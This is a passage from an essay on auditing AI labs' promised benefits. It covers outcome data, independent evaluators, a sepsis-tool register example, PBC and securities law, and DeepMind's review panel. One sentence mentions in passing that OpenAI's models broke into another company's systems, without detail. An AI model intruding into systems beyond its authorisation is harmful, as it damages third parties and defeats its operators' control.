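An evaluator of an AI system needs outcome data from the hospital, farm or electricity meter, and a log from the lab showing which version ran, when and for whom. Google has not published such a log for its cooling system. A customer can require these records in the contract, and has the most bargaining power before signing. Without a contract, access may depend on legal powers.

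### Costs and harms

Flyvbjerg and Bester found that railways cost 40 percent more than forecast on average, as well as attracting fewer passengers. A railway with both average errors would deliver less than half of the promised benefit for each pound spent:

0.66 / 1.40 ≈ 47 percent

An audit that counted only passengers would have missed much of the disappointment. The estimated saving from Streams also left out something important, the cost of the technology.

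Savings in staff time need particular care. Cost-benefit guidance from the Greater Manchester Combined Authority separates savings that release money from those that only free up capacity. If a hospital app saves nurses an hour a day, the hospital can treat more patients, but its wage bill stays the same. Both kinds of saving are benefits, but an auditor who counted the hour as both extra care and money saved would count it twice.

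Some harms appear only when an audit measures final outcomes, such as deaths. One of the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's sample, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, tested drugs known to suppress irregular heartbeats. Patients who took the drugs died at a higher rate than those given a placebo. An AI system could likewise improve the measure its makers chose while making patients worse off, so evaluators should list the likely harms in advance and measure them as carefully as the benefits.

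### Publication and repetition

The evaluator should commit to a publication date before seeing any results. Kaplan and Irvin looked for the main papers from 84 large trials and found all but 10, so a high publication rate is achievable. Unfavorable results can also be very valuable. The Women's Health Initiative trial of combined hormone therapy found harm, and Kaplan and Irvin cite an economic analysis that estimated a return of about $140 for every dollar spent on the research.

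The rule should cover publicity as well as papers, because DeepMind's announcement about Streams left out the main result. An audit agreement could require any press release about the results to give the main outcome first.

An audit's result can go out of date within a year or two, because AI systems change with each version and staff may come to trust them more or less. The US National Hurricane Center already repeats its audit by scoring its forecasts every year. British transport officials also update the corrections they use to offset optimism in project estimates. The UK government's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* reports that rail estimates made with the existing corrections and contingency rose by only 7 percent on average as projects advanced. Officials still decided to revise the corrections using the new data.

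### Independent evaluators

An evaluator can take a lab's money and still be independent, but only if the lab can't influence the result. A reasonable standard has five parts:

1. The evaluator makes the final choice of outcome and analysis.
2. The data comes directly from the hospital, meter or other source, without passing through the lab.
3. The lab can correct factual errors but can't delay or prevent publication.
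4. Nobody on the team holds the lab's shares, has recently worked for it or is discussing a job there.
5. The fee doesn't depend on the result, and preferably comes from a third party.

The first study of AI Consult fails the first part of this standard because OpenAI took part in the analysis. The later randomised trial passes it, as does the Innovation Growth Lab's AlphaFold study, although Google DeepMind supported that study.

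The evidence on whether funding affects a trial's results is mixed. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* links significant results with a trial's source of funding and with later changes to its main outcome. But companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials in Kaplan and Irvin's sample, and nearly all of those trials found no benefit. A government institute ran or oversaw most of them, and the researchers had named their outcomes in advance. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that strict rules can limit the influence of a company's money.

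### A specimen register entry

Suppose a company sells an AI triage tool for patients with suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each of 20 hospitals sees about 1,600 such patients a year. The entry could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Our tool will cut sepsis deaths in these hospitals by a tenth by the end of 2028." |
| Source | Company press release, 1 March 2027 |
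| Kind of claim | Dated forecast |
| Output | An urgency score within five minutes of arrival |
| Outcome | Death from any cause within 30 days |
| Population | Adults who arrive at the 20 emergency departments with suspected sepsis |
| Baseline | 10 percent died in 2026 |
| Comparison | Each hospital uses the tool in half the weeks of 2028, chosen at random, and its usual method in the rest |
| Size | About 16,000 patients in each group |
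| Delivered if | Deaths are at least 1 percentage point lower with the tool, and the 95 percent interval excludes zero |
| Missed if | The whole interval lies below a fall of 1 point |
| Otherwise | Unresolved |
| Data | Hospital records, the national death register and the company's log of software versions |
| Costs | Licence, installation, training and staff time |
| Harms | Longer waits and deaths among patients ranked as less urgent, unnecessary antibiotics, and worse results for any age group or sex |
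| Evaluator | A university team, paid by a health charity |
| Publication | By 31 July 2029, whatever the result |
| Repeat | In 2030, and after any major change to the software |

The figure of 16,000 patients leaves a margin above 13,500 because patients who arrive in the same week may have similar results. Suppose the study finds a death rate of 10 percent without the tool and 9.3 percent with it. The realisation ratio is then 70 percent, and the 95 percent interval for the fall runs from about 0.1 to 1.3 points. The tool probably saves lives, but the register would list the promise as unresolved because the true fall could be above or below the promised 1 point.

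### Benefits that arrive late

An audit entry can include a schedule for when the benefit should appear, which helps address labs' fair objection that an early audit will miss benefits that take years. The Greater Manchester Combined Authority guidance gives the example of a programme that helps unemployed people find work. Its planners expected 25 percent of the maximum yearly benefit in the first year, 65 percent in the second and 80 percent in the third, then a slow decline as some people lost their jobs again. Allowing for this schedule reduced the expected five-year benefit from £4.6 million to £2.9 million.

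A drug company could give dates for the first trial, the Phase II results and approval. Until the approval date, the register would list the medical benefit as "not yet due". If the company moved a date, the register would show the old date beside the new one, so that nobody could postpone failure indefinitely by changing the deadline.

A late benefit can still be worth a great deal. *The Green Book* reduces the value of future health benefits by 1.5 percent a year, so one that arrives ten years late keeps about 86 percent of its value:

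1 / 1.015¹⁰ ≈ 0.86

### A few large successes

Flyvbjerg and Bester tested whether a few successful public works projects make up for the rest, as investors expect of start-ups. In 80 percent of projects, extra benefits did not cover extra costs, and the gains from the other 20 percent were too small to make up the difference. *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database* objects that the data isn't complete enough to weigh all of a project's social costs and benefits. The test is therefore better evidence about forecasts than about total value.

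The objection is stronger for AI than for railways because a lab can copy successful software, such as AlphaFold, at little cost, while a railway can't carry a hundred times the passengers it was built for.

A portfolio audit, which covers many claims together, can test this directly. Suppose a lab makes ten promises, each worth £100 million. Nine deliver £10 million and one delivers £900 million. The median realisation ratio is 10 percent, but the total is:

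(9 × 10 + 900) / (10 × 100) = 99 percent

An audit should publish both the median, which is more useful to a hospital considering one product, and the total, which is more useful to a government deciding whether to support the whole field. Adding up the benefits requires a common unit, such as money or years of life, and a check that no two claims count the same benefit. To prevent double counting, the UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* recommends putting one team of analysts in charge of a programme's whole benefits case.

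### A full list of past claims

Famous cases are a poor sample of what labs promise. Researchers study AlphaFold because it succeeded, and journalists remember Streams partly because of the dispute over patient records. Flyvbjerg and Bester's sample of projects has a related problem, because well-managed projects are more likely to keep and release good data. They also note that governments mostly build the projects with the best forecasts, which favours projects whose forecasts are inflated.

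A portfolio audit would start with a full list of promised benefits. Auditors would collect every press release, blog post and published speech from the chosen labs over a fixed period, such as 2016 to 2023. Two people would independently extract the benefit claims and settle their differences before looking up any results. If the list were too long to investigate in full, the auditors would draw a random sample, so that forgotten products were as likely to be selected as famous ones.

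Some claims would have no usable data, and the audit should keep them in the total. Suppose a list contains 200 claims, of which 50 succeeded, 30 failed and 120 can't be checked. Among the claims with data, the success rate is 50 out of 80, or about 63 percent. Across the full list, it could be anywhere from 25 to 85 percent, depending on how many of the other 120 succeeded.

The full list of claims also helps answer the objection that audits favour whatever is easy to count. A hospital can measure deaths more easily than patients' dignity, and a lab that expects an audit may choose projects whose results are easy to measure. Auditors can't remove this bias, but they can show how large it might be by reporting how many claims they couldn't score and what those claims were about. Readers could then see if a lab had made only vague promises, because the audit would list them as unscored.

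For some unscored claims, auditors can still use interviews and documents to find out whether the system contributed to a change, even if they can't measure how much. The UK government recommends this approach when AI is introduced alongside many other reforms. Auditors should report these findings in words beside the numerical scores, because a percentage would suggest a precision the findings don't have.

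## Who can require an audit, and who can carry it out

No general law requires an AI lab to prove that it delivered the benefits it promised. Company law, advertising law and securities law each cover some of the claims a lab might make, and OpenAI has accepted a further duty in an agreement with California. To get more than these provide, an evaluator usually needs the lab's consent or the help of a customer who can insist on it.

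### What Delaware requires

Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both Delaware public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public benefit. Their directors have to balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of the people the company affects.

Section 366 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the company to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement covers the board's objectives, the standards it chose for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did.

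A lab could follow this list and produce something close to an audit, but it could also set itself easy objectives, measure them by the number of users and rate itself well. Delaware does not require a company to publish the statement or to use a third party's standard or certification, though the company's charter or bylaws may. Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* notes that other states are typically stricter on both points.

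The benefit can also be worded so broadly that almost any measure of success would fit. Anthropic's 2021 certificate of incorporation, quoted in Willison (2026), commits the company to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".

Because Anthropic doesn't have to publish its statements, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has issued any or what they contain. Its stock-market listing in November 2026 should change this in practice, since a statement sent to many public stockholders is unlikely to stay private. Those stockholders should receive one by November 2028.

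The listing also makes it easier for stockholders to sue directors for failing to balance the three interests. They can sue only if they together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In an unlisted company worth $1 trillion, they would need $20 billion of stock. Stockholders who meet the threshold would still have a hard case, because directors meet their duty if a decision is informed, disinterested and not one that every sensible person would reject. The directors owe no such duty to the patients or farmers whom the company has promised to help.

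Anthropic stockholders who wanted an independent audit could press for a bylaw change, but the founders would probably have to agree to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's share filing that a special class of share will let the founders largely run the company as long as enough of them stay. The founders and employees together can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help choose its directors.

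### OpenAI's agreement with California

On paper, OpenAI has a stricter duty. It restructured in October 2025, and in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) it agreed that its public benefit corporation would publish "fully public reports at least annually" to demonstrate progress toward its mission. The duty comes from this agreement, since Delaware doesn't require public benefit corporations to issue annual public reports. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* incorrectly describes such reports as mandatory for every public benefit corporation.

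The first report was due around the end of October 2026, though it is hard to confirm whether OpenAI has published it. The agreement specifies no measure, baseline or outside evaluator. The duty to "demonstrate" progress also encourages OpenAI to list only its successes.

OpenAI's senior managers must be available to the office of California's attorney general every quarter, and the company must supply timely information about its progress. But the attorney general can charge OpenAI's nonprofit for outside experts only when they review a major transaction, such as a change of control. The agreement provides no money for an expert to check the annual report.

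Delaware's attorney general also reviewed the restructuring. According to Delaware News (2025), she legally represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She therefore represents people who can't hold the company's directors to account themselves.

OpenAI's critics have mostly asked about things other than the benefits it has delivered. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), from a campaign that opposed the restructuring, lists eight topics for the first report, including how the nonprofit's safety committee has used its powers and how directors handle conflicts of interest. The *OpenAI Report Card* criticizes the nonprofit because only two of its 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board. These are reasonable priorities in a year when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, but OpenAI could cover all eight topics without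 reporting any measured benefits.

### Advertising, securities and environmental claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. In 2024 it took action against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, although a test had found it 53 percent accurate on general text.

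The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pursues companies that mislead investors. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false statements about their use of AI. In 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a voice system for drive-through restaurants, which still needed human help with most orders.

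In each of these cases, a company misdescribed what its product did at the time. The same rules could apply to a lab that invented an accuracy figure or overstated an energy saving to its customers. They are much weaker against forecasts, because a forecast doesn't become unlawful when it fails to come true. A regulator or investor generally has to show that the speaker didn't believe the forecast or had no reasonable basis for it. This makes it very hard to prosecute someone over a hope that wasn't met, such as Hassabis's for Isomorphic's first trials.

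A 1995 US law also protects listed companies from private lawsuits over forecasts that come with meaningful warnings. It does not cover statements in an initial public offering, so Anthropic's forecasts in its prospectus had less protection than similar ones it makes now. But securities law protects investors, so a broken promise to hospital patients counts only if it would have mattered to someone buying shares.

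Aspirations carry even less legal risk for the company that makes them. American courts treat vague praise as "puffery", which no reasonable buyer would rely on, and "benefits all of humanity" is probably vague enough to qualify. Under these rules, a lab takes on more legal risk by publishing a number than by promising to transform medicine.

Under an EU directive due to apply from 27 September 2026, a company that advertises its future environmental performance to consumers needs a detailed public plan with measurable, time-bound targets. An independent expert must regularly check the company's progress and make the findings available to consumers, which is close to a compulsory audit of the company's forecast.

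But the directive covers marketing to consumers. Google's claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10 percent would probably fall outside it, because Google was speaking largely to policymakers and describing what other people might achieve with AI. A companion proposal, the Green Claims Directive, would have required companies to get specific environmental claims verified before using them, but it stalled in 2025.

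### DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers

DeepMind tried voluntary scrutiny in 2016, when it appointed nine Independent Reviewers to examine its health work. They included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet, and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament who became chair. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman picked the reviewers himself, and wrote in their first report that he wanted people who "could be angry and critical".

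Members of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel had unusual powers for a company panel. They signed no non-disclosure agreements, could speak to the press whenever they liked and set their own agenda (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017). Their only obligation was to publish an annual report. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year to hire experts of their choice, and agreed to cover the £59,315 they spent in the first year. Hetan Shah, director of the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies should follow the example.

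The money paid for some useful technical work. A security firm inspected the Streams app and DeepMind's data centre, and found ten minor weaknesses and one of medium severity. An ergonomics consultancy found that clinicians couldn't operate the app in surgical gloves. The panel also asked a kidney specialist from another hospital to review the project. The panel warned that alerts were only one part of kidney care and fixing one bottleneck could leave others in place. That may help explain why Streams did not improve patients' recovery.

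The panel described the use of Royal Free patients' records as the most important question before it, but had no authority over the hospital trust. Its lawyers concluded that DeepMind had only processed data on the trust's behalf and that the trust was therefore responsible for any breach of data protection law, so the panel declined to comment further. The Information Commissioner, who did have power over the trust, ruled against it a day before the panel's report appeared. Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren’t clear how it uses health data* quoted Jon Baines, a data-protection specialist who generally approved of the panel's findings but thought the panel needed an expert in his field.

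The reviewers had even less evidence on patients' health. In 2017 none of DeepMind's projects had completed an assessment in real clinical use. A year later the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) had seen promising preliminary data on Streams but was still waiting for the formal evaluation. It set out 12 principles for judging the company, which DeepMind accepted. One was to share evidence of effectiveness and avoid "over-claiming".

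The panel also asked what would happen if Alphabet, DeepMind's owner, overruled DeepMind's promises, and recommended finding a way to make them last. Five months later, on 13 November 2018, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. Research Professional News reported that the panel would close as a result. According to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*, DeepMind's reason was that the panel focused too much on Britain to suit an international business.

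That may have been true, but the panel no longer existed when the evaluation came out in July 2019, so it could not object when DeepMind's announcement left out the disappointing main result. The omission looks like a clear case of the over-claiming that DeepMind had agreed to avoid.

The panel could inspect almost anything DeepMind held, including unredacted contracts. It couldn't investigate the hospital, and £50,000 would not have paid for a large study of patients. Its independence also depended on DeepMind's goodwill. Under terms agreed in 2018, members would receive £6,157 a year, DeepMind's head of applied AI would have the final say on new members, and the panel would give five working days' notice before publishing anything outside its annual report. A hospital could avoid the worst of these weaknesses if its contract with the company provided for the reviewers and their funding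 until the evaluation is complete.

### Possible auditors

No existing institution has everything an audit of AI's benefits needs. The table gives a rough comparison, and the details vary by country.

| Auditor | Access | Skill | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics office | Population and business records, but not a lab's systems | Measurement and linking of records | High |
| Public auditor | Government records, and some contractors' records | Costs and value for money | High |
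| Health-technology assessor | Evidence that makers submit to win public funding | Clinical benefit and cost | High, though health budgets may influence it |
| University researchers | Public data, plus whatever labs and hospitals agree to share | Trials and other causal methods | Depends on funding and contracts |
| AI institutes and testing groups | Models, sometimes before release | Capabilities and safety | Mixed, because many rely on labs for access |

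In medicine, health-technology assessors are the best placed to require an audit, because they advise on or decide whether a health system should pay for a product. Germany already uses this power for some health apps. Since 2020, a maker without enough evidence has been able to get a provisional listing, normally for a year, during which public insurers pay for the app. To keep the app listed, the maker has to show a benefit to patients in a comparative study.

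Hospitals can also use payment as leverage. DeepMind told its reviewers in 2018 that it wanted to tie hospitals' payments, where possible, to measurable improvements in outcomes. Under such a contract, both sides would have to agree in advance on how to measure improvement.

This approach doesn't work for AlphaFold, which scientists use for free. University researchers are the natural auditors for AlphaFold because public databases already hold most of the evidence. For a claim about jobs or national energy use, a statistics office would have the best data but would need someone else to design the comparison. A public auditor makes the most sense when a government has bought the system.

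AI institutes know the most about the systems, but they rarely have medical, farming or energy records. Their work has shown that labs can give outsiders deep access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes how Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement includes a secure workspace, disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and rules on publication. A lab that can do this for safety testing can hardly argue that secrecy prevents it from giving a benefit auditor a log of which software version a hospital used.

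### Proposals for compulsory reporting

Proposals for public reporting have so far focused on governance and risk. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, calls for a second prospectus covering AI's risks to the public. He points out that the investor prospectus grew out of the railway manias. A public prospectus could also cover promised benefits, so that readers could see the evidence on both benefits and risks.

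The end of DeepMind's panel is a strong argument for making such reports compulsory, because a company can withdraw from voluntary scrutiny just before the results arrive. Requiring reports from every lab would also be fairer, because at present a lab that publishes a disappointing evaluation looks worse than one that never commissioned any.

Opponents can reply that labs don't control most of the outcomes. OpenAI can report how many clinics use its model, but only the clinics know what happened to their patients. Large studies are expensive, and a small company might stop offering a useful product rather than pay for one. In the United States, companies might also challenge the rule as compelled speech.

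A more serious objection is that labs would respond to audits by making fewer or vaguer promises. Something similar may have happened with safety. Under SB 53, California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI wrote a separate framework to comply with this law and the EU's AI rules, and made it narrower and weaker than its existing voluntary one. Fewer inflated promises would be an improvement, but a rule that applied only to claims with numbers would give labs a reason to leave numbers out.

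One way to reduce that problem is to attach the duty to large labs instead of to particular claims. Each year, a lab could have to list every public benefit claim it made three years earlier, including vague ones, and state what evidence now exists and who collected it. "No evidence" would be an acceptable answer, so the rule wouldn't force anyone to pay for a trial. An outside auditor would check that the list was complete and that the lab had described the evidence fairly, which is far cheaper than measuring every outcome.
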